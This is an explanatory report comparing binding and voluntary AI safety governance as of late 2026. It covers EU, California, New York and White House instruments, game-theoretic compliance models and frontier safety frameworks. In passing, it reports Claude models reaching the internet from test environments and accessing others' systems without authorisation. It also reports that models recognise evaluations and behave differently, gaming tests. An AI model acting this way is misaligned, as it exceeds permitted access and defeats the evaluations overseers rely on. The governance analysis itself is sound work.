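# Which AI safety tasks need binding institutions and which work by voluntary coordination

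## The safety tasks and the two ways of organising them

AI safety governance consists of the laws, agreements and institutions that governments and companies use to try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It deals mostly with frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The dangers include models that help people carry out biological, chemical or computer attacks, and models that act in ways their developers did not intend.

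Some of this governance is legally binding. The European Union can fine a developer that fails to assess the risks of its largest models, and California can sue one that breaks its own published safety rules. Much of the rest is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

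AI safety governance consists of several distinct jobs, and an arrangement that works well for writing a technical standard may be useless for finding out whether a rival state is secretly training a model. People nevertheless tend to argue about law and voluntary agreement as if one answer had to cover every job. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that after the signing, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, who told NPR that nothing would reduce the risks except legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

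### Seven tasks

Norm setting means deciding what a careful developer does. The White House accord contains a rough norm that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A usable standard would have to specify which systems count, what "unintended" means and how to test for compliance. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work on standards and best practices.

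Promise keeping starts when a commitment begins to require money or time. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have promised to form internal teams by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. Keeping that promise means having those teams in place in January and listening to them when a launch is late. Many developers put their longer-term promises into a safety framework, a published document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the steps it will take if it finds them.

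Capability evaluation means testing what a model can do, above all whether it could help cause serious harm. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, an executive order of 2 June 2026 puts the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, in charge of classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models.

Incident reporting begins when something has gone wrong. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. California's law requires developers to report the most serious events, called critical safety incidents, to the state. A good reporting system also collects near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

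Compute accounting means measuring and declaring the computing operations used to train or run a model, or the chips available for the work. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The EU AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission after a training run passes 10^25 FLOP, so they have to count the operations they use.

In an audit, an outside party checks whether a developer's statements about itself are true. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

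Verification means gathering evidence, independent of a party's own word, that the party is keeping a commitment. The term is used mainly for agreements between states. Verification usually starts with a declaration, a state's formal statement of what it holds or does. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then check nuclear declarations on site. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) report in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that some observers have asked whether AI might need a partly similar system, with inspectors detecting and visiting large data centres.

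The tasks depend on one another. An auditor needs a norm to check against, and measured compute often determines which companies a norm covers, so a failure at one task can easily be mistaken for a failure at another.

### What makes a rule hard or soft

A binding institution is a body or law that can legally require someone to act and impose consequences if they do not. Soft coordination covers pledges, standards, codes and information sharing that the law does not require. Real arrangements often fall between the two.

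*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper on international law, makes a finer distinction by describing any rule along three dimensions. Obligation is how far the rule legally binds a party, which opens that party's conduct to scrutiny under legal procedures. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to implement, interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes over it and possibly to make further rules. Each dimension can vary independently of the others. An arrangement counts as hard when all three are high, or at least when obligation and delegation are.

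Treaties provide the clearest examples of mixtures. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but the parties gave almost no authority to anyone else. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was also binding, but its drafters kept most of its commitments vague. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. Imprecise rules can still be hard law if a strong third party interprets them. For example, the Sherman Act, the founding US antitrust statute, is loosely worded, but courts have the power to apply it.

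The AI instruments of 2026 are uneven in the same way. The White House accord had no legal force when the companies signed it in September and still has none, but it has become more precise. The original text set no dates, and on 3 December the White House published five deadlines. Under the last, which is worded less firmly than the others, each company will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

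The June executive order places no duty on developers, and section 3(c) rules out reading it as authority for any mandatory licence or clearance before release. But it gives the director of the NSA the final decision on which models count as "covered frontier models". The criteria are classified, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. Ropes & Gray warn that voluntary frameworks with wide participation tend to become the expected standard of care, and that companies that stay out may come under informal pressure.

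California's SB 53 combines the dimensions in another way. The law is binding, and the state's attorney general can enforce it in court, but each developer writes much of the content of its own safety framework and must then follow it.

Abbott and colleagues define a rule's hardness independently of whether anyone obeys it, because including obedience in the definition would make it impossible to ask whether hard rules produce more obedience. They also do not rank hard arrangements above soft ones. States often choose softer forms where they disagree about the norms or guard their autonomy closely, and the realistic alternative in such cases may be no agreement.

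### The instruments at the end of 2026

The main instruments that apply to frontier developers in Europe and the United States fall into two groups, depending on whether they carry a fine.

| Instrument | Date | Who it binds | Scope | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Providers of such models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Documentation and copyright; for the largest models also evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
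| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Nobody by law; providers may sign | Detailed ways of meeting the Act's duties | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties fall on those with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
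| US executive order | 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies; developers may take part | Classified cyber benchmarks; government access up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None for developers |
| CAISI agreements | First signed August 2024 | Nobody by law; OpenAI and Anthropic signed first | Government testing of models before and after release | None |
| White House Joint Commitment | 29 September 2026 | Nobody by law; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed | Internal controls, internal checking team, external auditor, board committee | None |

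Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government body that tests models by agreement with their developers. Duball calls the White House accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and he found no mechanism for enforcing it.

A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million in Europe. California's limit is $1 million per violation regardless of company size, which a frontier developer could easily pay. The EU Code of Practice is not backed by fines, but a provider can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A provider that declines to sign must show the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, that it meets the same duties by other means.

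None of the US federal instruments in the table obliges a developer to do anything. The accord does allow for later legislation, however: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Soft arrangements often serve as drafts for binding ones. The ozone regime, for example, went from a vague convention to the precise and binding Montreal Protocol in two years.

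### Two earlier attempts to divide the work

In 2023, two groups of researchers tried to divide international AI governance into parts and decide what kind of institution each part needed.

Ho and colleagues listed eight functions that international bodies might perform. Four concern research and access: conducting or supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms and standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. They concluded that standards and help in applying them would serve to harmonise regulation between countries, with no need for monitoring or input controls. For managing geopolitical risks, such as states racing one another, they concluded that monitoring and input controls would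 help but standards would not.

The list does not match the seven tasks one to one. Audits and evaluations both fall under monitoring compliance, compute accounting belongs with the control of inputs, and incident reporting has no entry of its own. The researchers grouped functions by institution rather than by whether they were binding or voluntary. For instance, they proposed a single governance organisation to set standards and possibly to monitor compliance with them. They described monitoring as ranging from self-reporting by states, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections on the IAEA model. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, falls between the two because it examines whether countries adopt good rules. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree to it. When the researchers looked for existing international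 efforts, they found bodies working on consensus and on standards, as well as export controls on chips, but listed nothing for monitoring compliance.

The other attempt addresses binding force directly. In 2023 the Carnegie Council, a nonprofit concerned with ethics in international affairs, published *A Framework for the International Governance of AI*, which drew on workshops it had organised with the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE. The framework proposed five components for a global system: a neutral technical organisation to track which standards gain acceptance, a toolbox for certifying that organisations meet them, technical tools for auditing and validation, a Global AI Observatory to collect and publish information, and "a normative governance capability with limited enforcement powers". A later paper by Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, *Given the Absence of Hard Law,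 the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, examines which of the five need a treaty.

They think only the last of these, the capability with enforcement powers, requires an international treaty. They give no separate argument for this, so the reason must come from their definition of soft law as norms, codes and standards that "lack the enforceable character of hard law". A body with the power to compel would therefore need a basis in hard law. The original framework did not mention a treaty and suggested that UN agencies could develop the capability together, though in an article two days later the Carnegie Council (2023) acknowledged that it "may take more time to develop" than the rest.

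Put that way, the claim is close to true by definition, since enforcement needs enforceable law. Wallach and colleagues' choice to assign a global incident database, compute monitoring and the certification of AI systems to soft law is more contestable. They say they would prefer a treaty, but they argue for starting with soft law largely because they think the work cannot wait for one. They also use "soft law" more broadly than most people would, counting insurance requirements and conditions for publishing research, which can hurt a company or a scientist who ignores them. A task that needs no treaty may still need a domestic statute. California, for example, compels incident reports without any international agreement.

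Extending the Carnegie division from treaties to law in general gives the hypothesis that every safety task except enforcement can be done voluntarily. An incident database that stays nearly empty until a law requires developers to report incidents would be evidence against this hypothesis, as would auditors who see only what the company chooses to show them. A legal requirement that produces prompt paperwork but no better information would be evidence for it.

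## When a safety rule holds without enforcement

Voluntary effort can be enough for a safety task if a developer would gain nothing by neglecting its share. Scholars of international relations worked this out for states, which have no government above them to enforce their agreements. The same reasoning applies fairly well to companies in areas that no law covers.

### Two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, want to exchange reports of attacks on their models, and each has designed its own report format. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first in each pair.

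| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format 1 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If developer B is going to use format 1, developer A does best to use it too, because using a different format would cut A's payoff from 3 to 0. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The developers disagree about which format is better, but once they have settled on one, nobody needs to monitor them. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, calls such an arrangement self-enforcing. In his strict sense of the term, defecting must hurt the defector immediately and directly, not through how others later respond. His examples include product standards and the conventions that govern radio and air traffic.

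Now suppose that the same developers are deciding how long to test a new model before launch.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts testing short | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by cutting its testing short, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2, although each would have got 3 if both had tested fully. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Stein argues that an agreement to escape it needs some way to monitor cheating and secure compliance. He adds that in some related games only certain parties are tempted to cheat. A rule then has to restrain those parties and reassure the others that the restraint is working. AI testing might be like this if most developers would test fully as long as one or two aggressive rivals did the same.

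Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only model of cooperation. Snidal argued that coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas lead to institutions that differ in stability and in how easily they adapt. A shared report format is stable because no developer wants to abandon it alone. For the same reason, developers may be stuck with a poor format for years.

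Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues against sorting problems into one game or the other. Nearly every attempt to cooperate starts with bargaining over which of many possible deals to adopt, and most deals then need enforcing. Two developers that both favour thorough testing may argue for months about whose tests to use, and after they agree, each will still be tempted to skip some. On this view, agreeing on a rule and keeping to it are two stages of the same problem, and success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second.

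Fearon also complains that most of the work in building such models is deciding what the payoffs are. That complaint applies to the second table, which assumes that speed wins customers and that most of the harm from a bad launch falls on other people. A developer that expected to bear the harm itself might test fully without any agreement.

Rival developers usually compete over more than one launch, which can make a voluntary agreement hold even in a prisoner's dilemma. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next launch relative to the present one. Suppose each developer threatens to abandon full testing permanently if the other ever tests less than fully. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − δ), while breaking it is worth 4 now and 2 at every later launch, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ) in total. A developer therefore does at least as well by keeping the agreement whenever δ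 is at least one half.

The threat works only if each developer can see what the other is doing and expects the game to continue. Stein doubted that states often meet the second condition, because a state can disappear and the stakes are usually too high to risk being exploited. A developer that believed the next model would settle the race would likewise give little weight to later launches. Fearon adds that parties have more reason to hold out for better terms when they expect a deal to last, so a long horizon can delay an agreement even though it makes the agreement easier to keep.

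### The compliance condition

The same reasoning gives a test for a single firm facing a rule. Let c be the cost of complying and b the private benefit, such as customers won or accidents avoided. Let p be the probability that an authority detects and punishes a violation, and F the penalty. A firm that complies ends up with b − c. A firm that breaks the rule forgoes the benefit, saves the cost and expects to lose pF. A firm that cares only about expected money therefore complies if

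b + pF ≥ c.

If b alone is at least as large as c, the rule needs no penalty. Otherwise the expected penalty must be at least c − b. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, apply the same principle to treaties. They argue that a violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it could gain from the violation. They add that the punishment need not match the harm done to others. Matching that harm may be fair, but the harm doesn't affect the violator's incentive.

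A hypothetical developer's safety framework commits it to a round of testing that costs $40 million, including the cost of delaying the launch. The testing brings the developer $10 million in benefits, $30 million less than it costs. Even if the authorities were certain to detect a breach and impose SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million (California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025), the benefits of testing plus the avoided penalty would total only $11 million.

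Other penalties that lawmakers have considered or adopted would change the result. SB 53's cap was $10 million before amendments lowered it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The European Commission's *Article 101* page on the AI Act gives the relevant EU cap as 3% of turnover. The next table assumes that the developer spent $500 million on computing power for the model and has an annual turnover of $20 billion.

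| Penalty | Maximum F in the example | Lowest p that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted, one violation | $1 million | None |
| SB 53 before the cut, one violation | $10 million | None |
| SB 1047, first violation | $50 million | 60% |
| SB 1047, later violation | $150 million | 20% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 5% |

The last figure makes EU enforcement look stronger than it is. The Commission can impose a fine up to the ceiling but doesn't have to, and it must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. So p in the condition has to cover detection, proof and the decision to punish. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, the developer would face a $60 million fine, and p would have to be 50%.

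The California figure, however, may be too pessimistic. The cap applies to each violation, so 30 proven violations would close the gap. A developer may also have to pay damages. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Liability for even part of such an event would far exceed the fine.

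Reputation can matter as much as a fine. If R is the value of the business a developer would lose if a violation became public, the condition becomes b + p(F + R) ≥ c. With R at $150 million, a 20% chance of exposure is enough to close the gap without any fine. A small fine may then be useful mainly because it comes with an official finding that customers and investors believe. Reputation won't deter violations if customers never hear about them or don't care.

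### Making violations visible

Compliance with a rule can depend greatly on what it regulates, as the rules against oil pollution by tankers show. Downs and colleagues retell the case from the work of the political scientist Ronald Mitchell. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the governments instead required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, so that the water a ship took on for stability no longer mixed with oil. The tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry, yet compliance was almost perfect.

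The new rule raised p because an inspector in port can see a tank, whereas a discharge in mid-ocean usually has no witnesses. It also raised F because ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate or turn it away, and a day of detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine. Mitchell and others in what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school had cited the case as evidence that transparency and cooperation secure compliance. Downs and colleagues reply that the transparency worked because a serious penalty backed it.

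The lesson is harder to apply to AI. A ballast tank is easy to check for, and it reliably reduces pollution once a ship has one. A published safety framework is just as easy to check for, but a developer with an excellent framework can still test its models badly.

Research on domestic law also provides some support for penalties. Rechtschaffen (2000) reviewed the enforcement of US environmental law and concluded that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions. He recommended combining enforcement with compulsory disclosure and more help for firms trying to comply.

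### Hidden information

A developer usually knows far more than any outsider about whether it has kept a rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found systemic opacity in the industry and listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas where information is lacking. Developers also have private information about their costs. A developer could tell a regulator, for example, that full testing would cost $40 million when the true figure is $15 million. Fearon describes similar bluffing in negotiations between states, where each side hides the least it would accept.

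Compulsory disclosure can fix some kinds of opacity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from software that advises US judges on sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. COMPAS, the best-known sentencing program, is opaque because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. If a law forced the maker to publish the method, anyone with statistical training could assess it. But some recent frontier models can tell when someone is testing them and behave differently, and Rost argues that even full access to a model's internal parameters and training records does not solve that problem.

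If Rost is right, a large penalty is of limited use in such cases, because the developer may not know whether its model meets the rule. A regulator can still punish a developer for skipping a test, but has more difficulty punishing one whose model gamed the test. Rost's ratings are the judgments of one analyst, and he acknowledges that the six cases cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions, since the most capable systems are also the ones under voluntary commitments.

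### The threat of regulation

Firms sometimes adopt an unprofitable rule, even with no penalty for breaking it, because they expect a law if they refuse. Political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once the companies had headed off the legislation, governments put little pressure on them to keep their promises. The two industries then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to the market incentives each one faced.

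In the compliance condition, the threat of a law counts as an extra benefit of complying. Suppose that a law would cost the developer in the earlier example $200 million, and that keeping its voluntary commitment reduces the chance of the law by 15 percentage points. Compliance is then worth an extra $30 million, exactly enough to close the gap. But the developer's rivals also escape the law, whether or not they test, so each company would prefer the others to do the expensive work. The benefit also shrinks once legislators lose interest. Threats should therefore be better at getting companies to sign commitments than at making them honour the costly ones years later, and the European cases fit that pattern.

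A credible threat of legislation may not produce a working scheme in the first place. Niclas Meyer studied self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of ship, rail and road. The industry believed the European Commission's threat to legislate, and public bodies had a fairly high degree of control over the private process. Self-regulation still failed, a result Meyer calls puzzling for the theory.

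The AI schemes of 2026 differ in their legal backing. The AI Act already backs the EU Code of Practice, while the companies that signed the White House accord have only a hint that legislation may follow.

### When high compliance means little

One way to test whether voluntary rules work is to count how often people keep them. The managerial school did roughly this for treaties. It concluded that states generally complied, that enforcement contributed little to their compliance, and that most failures came from vague wording, lack of capacity or changes beyond a government's control.

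Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with their treaties, but dispute that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They give the example of a school board member who wants to cut music funding. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has kept its funding. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the orchestras in her district may now be choosing easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they avoid ones they expect to break.

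Downs and colleagues ask how deep an agreement is, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. In their model of a trade agreement, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation as an agreement gets deeper. If two countries start with tariffs of 100%, a punishment lasting two periods can sustain a 5% reduction, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37%.

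They find a similar pattern in actual treaties. The first agreement from the SALT talks between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of long-range land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and the second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Both were easy to keep. The Montreal Protocol is a less expected example, because most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that it codified reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. The protocol is therefore weaker evidence for binding rules than it first appears. Where agreements became much more demanding, as in world trade and European integration, member states strengthened enforcement at the same time.

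Some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are exceptions, because they required deep cuts without providing for enforcement. However, the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to say what the parties would have done without the treaties. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement have combined. They concentrate on enforcement because governments know how to change it.

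Compliance is an especially poor measure of a rule's effect in AI, because developers write many of their own commitments. Under SB 53, a company could comply perfectly with its own framework by promising only what it already does, while a more ambitious company could look worse because it sometimes fell short. If the signatories of the White House accord already had internal safety teams in September, having them at the end of December would not show that the accord changed anything. Judging a voluntary scheme therefore requires an estimate of what developers would have done without it.

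### The case against early mandates

If there is a gap between b and c, a voluntary rule will probably fail, but a government may not be able to write a better one.

Regulators often know less than the firms they regulate. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) observe in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that regulators generally lack the expertise and resources to handle complex fields alone. They think AI makes both shortages worse because it is complicated and changes quickly. A badly designed rule can destroy public trust in a technology or even wipe out a new market. In terms of the compliance condition, a mistaken mandate may raise c without making anyone safer, and a heavy fine will then make every developer waste money in the same way. Erdélyi and Goldsmith credit binding law with making commitments more credible and harder to renegotiate, but they want companies and researchers to help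 regulators write it.

That remedy increases the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials who depend on a few large developers for technical advice may adopt those developers' existing practices as the standard. Large companies can meet such a standard cheaply, but smaller rivals may not be able to. Politicians can also weaken a mandate from the start. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders set trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat when a domestic industry demands protection. California cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 by 90%, which, whatever the reason, weakened the deterrent for large developers.

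Lock-in is the danger that an early rule will outlive the conditions that made it sensible. Companies build their procedures around the rule, officials learn to administer it, and both become reluctant to change. Bommasani and colleagues find that early choices about the internet's design and governance had similar lasting effects. They advise policymakers to keep the thresholds in AI rules adjustable and to be ready to replace the measure itself if it stops being useful. But they do not recommend waiting, since a decision to leave a technology alone can also become hard to reverse.

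These objections apply most strongly to mandates that prescribe a particular safety method, since the method may be wrong, and much less to a duty to disclose test results or report accidents. A regulator can impose such a duty when it knows fairly little, and it will learn from what companies report. It can still ask for the wrong information or collect reports that nobody has time to read.

### Four questions for each task

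The analysis suggests four questions to ask about any safety task. The first is whether a developer gains more than it loses by complying. If so, a shared standard or a pledge may be enough. Otherwise, something has to make up the difference, such as a fine, liability, lost customers or fear of a stricter law.

A safety rule is also more likely to hold without enforcement if outsiders can observe compliance, because customers and rivals may punish a violation even if no government does. If compliance is hidden, a larger penalty achieves little until someone also has the power to inspect the company, and a company that is cheating has no reason to grant that power voluntarily.

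It also matters whether one defector spoils the result. A database of AI accidents is still useful if only four out of five developers contribute to it. But if four developers hold back models that could help people make biological weapons and the fifth releases one, their restraint prevents much less harm. It also may not last, because each of the four loses business by holding back. Tasks like this need nearly universal participation, which is hard to get voluntarily from the developers with the most to gain by staying out.

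Finally, it matters how often the rule needs revision. A test for dangerous capabilities may be out of date within months, and a legislature cannot rewrite a statute that often. That is a reason to keep the details of the test out of the statute, but the statute can still require the test and leave the details to a body that can change them quickly. Similarly, an international committee revises the Basel standards on bank capital without a treaty, and national regulators give them legal force.

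## Writing shared safety standards

Writing a safety norm should be the easiest of the seven tasks to do voluntarily. Signing a text requires little of developers, and most of them gain from knowing what governments and customers expect. The best test of this so far began in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the UK.

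In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. If nothing could reduce the risk, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in France. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

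Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed the commitments. Four more companies joined later, making 20 in all. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so the deadline probably led several companies to publish sooner. But METR's count was still twelve in December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that had published nothing, including the French developer Mistral. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), none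 of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

The ideas in these documents spread more widely than the documents themselves. In December 2024, a Chinese industry association issued safety commitments that 17 companies signed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that they closely resembled the Seoul text, including its promises on transparency and testing for severe threats. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which staff of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent contributed, recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment. Companies in both countries adopted this vocabulary without being forced to.

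### One threshold, part by part

A capability threshold links a danger to a test and then to a required response. One example is OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, in the version current in December 2025.

The danger is that someone with little training could use a model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives such a person meaningful help that the tools available in 2021 could not.

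Nobody can test this directly, so developers instead ask models questions written by biologists and run uplift trials, which compare how well novices perform with and without the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic combined uplift trials with a public biology benchmark and a test of whether the model could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen.

OpenAI's threshold contains no test score, so people at the company have to judge from the results whether the model's help amounts to "meaningful" assistance. If they decide it does, OpenAI may not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must also have appropriate security controls during development. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards against the risk during development too, even if it has no plans to release the model.

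Other developers describe much the same danger but set different thresholds for it. The wordings below come from the December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Developer | Whom the model would have to help | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None in the threshold |
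| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill, in one of several scenarios | Whatever the model "uniquely" enables |
| Microsoft (High) | Experts making a novel weapon, or people with moderate skill making a known one | None in the threshold |
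| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | None in the threshold |

The third column matters more than it may seem. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that most frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems, which can make a growing danger look normal. If each new model makes an attack 10% easier than the best model already available, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as easy. A baseline fixed in 2021 would show the whole increase.

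### How far the frameworks agree

All twelve frameworks that METR examined included safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven also covered the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The frameworks most often covered the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

The policies have much less in common on the commitments that could stop a launch. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. All three were core parts of the Seoul pledge, but 19 months after the summit, only six of the 20 signatories had put them all in writing: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

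Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores aren't surprising, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods, but a developer that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who may veto a launch and whether internal auditors play a part. Companies could adopt those practices without new science.

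*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that the differences between frameworks also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed a company's threshold or to compare companies' requirements. It warns that without common minimum thresholds, competition could drive standards down.

Developers have tried to narrow the differences between their safety frameworks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 it published a series of technical reports on putting the frameworks into practice, covering capability assessments, risk thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessment. The reports give engineers at different companies a shared vocabulary and describe the available methods, but each company still chooses its own thresholds, and the frameworks differ most on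 these.

### How the norms entered the law

Some who welcomed the Seoul commitments saw them as a step toward regulation. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. California and the European Union have since written safety frameworks into law, in quite different ways.

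SB 53 lists the subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including the thresholds for identifying catastrophic risk, but lets the developer decide how high to set them. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a company's own framework. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to break and a breach can lead to a fine. Most of the frameworks already used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development.

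The AI Office organised the drafting of the EU Code of Practice, starting in September 2024. Independent experts chaired the working groups, and nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. After three drafts, the final text appeared in July 2025, more than two months late.

Under the Code, a developer must divide each serious risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The Code also names four risks that every signatory with a model in the highest category must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In METR's survey, only Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed manipulation as a risk in their own frameworks, so the Code called for a commitment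 that most developers had not made voluntarily.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed, even though it had published no framework after Seoul. Signing the Code made it easier for a company to show compliance with the AI Act, whereas the Seoul commitments offered no comparable benefit for writing a framework.

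### Why banks adopted the Basel standards

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a well-known example of a body whose standards spread around the world without a treaty. Central bank governors of the leading industrial countries created it in 1974. Under its charter, the Committee has no formal authority over states, and its decisions have no legal force.

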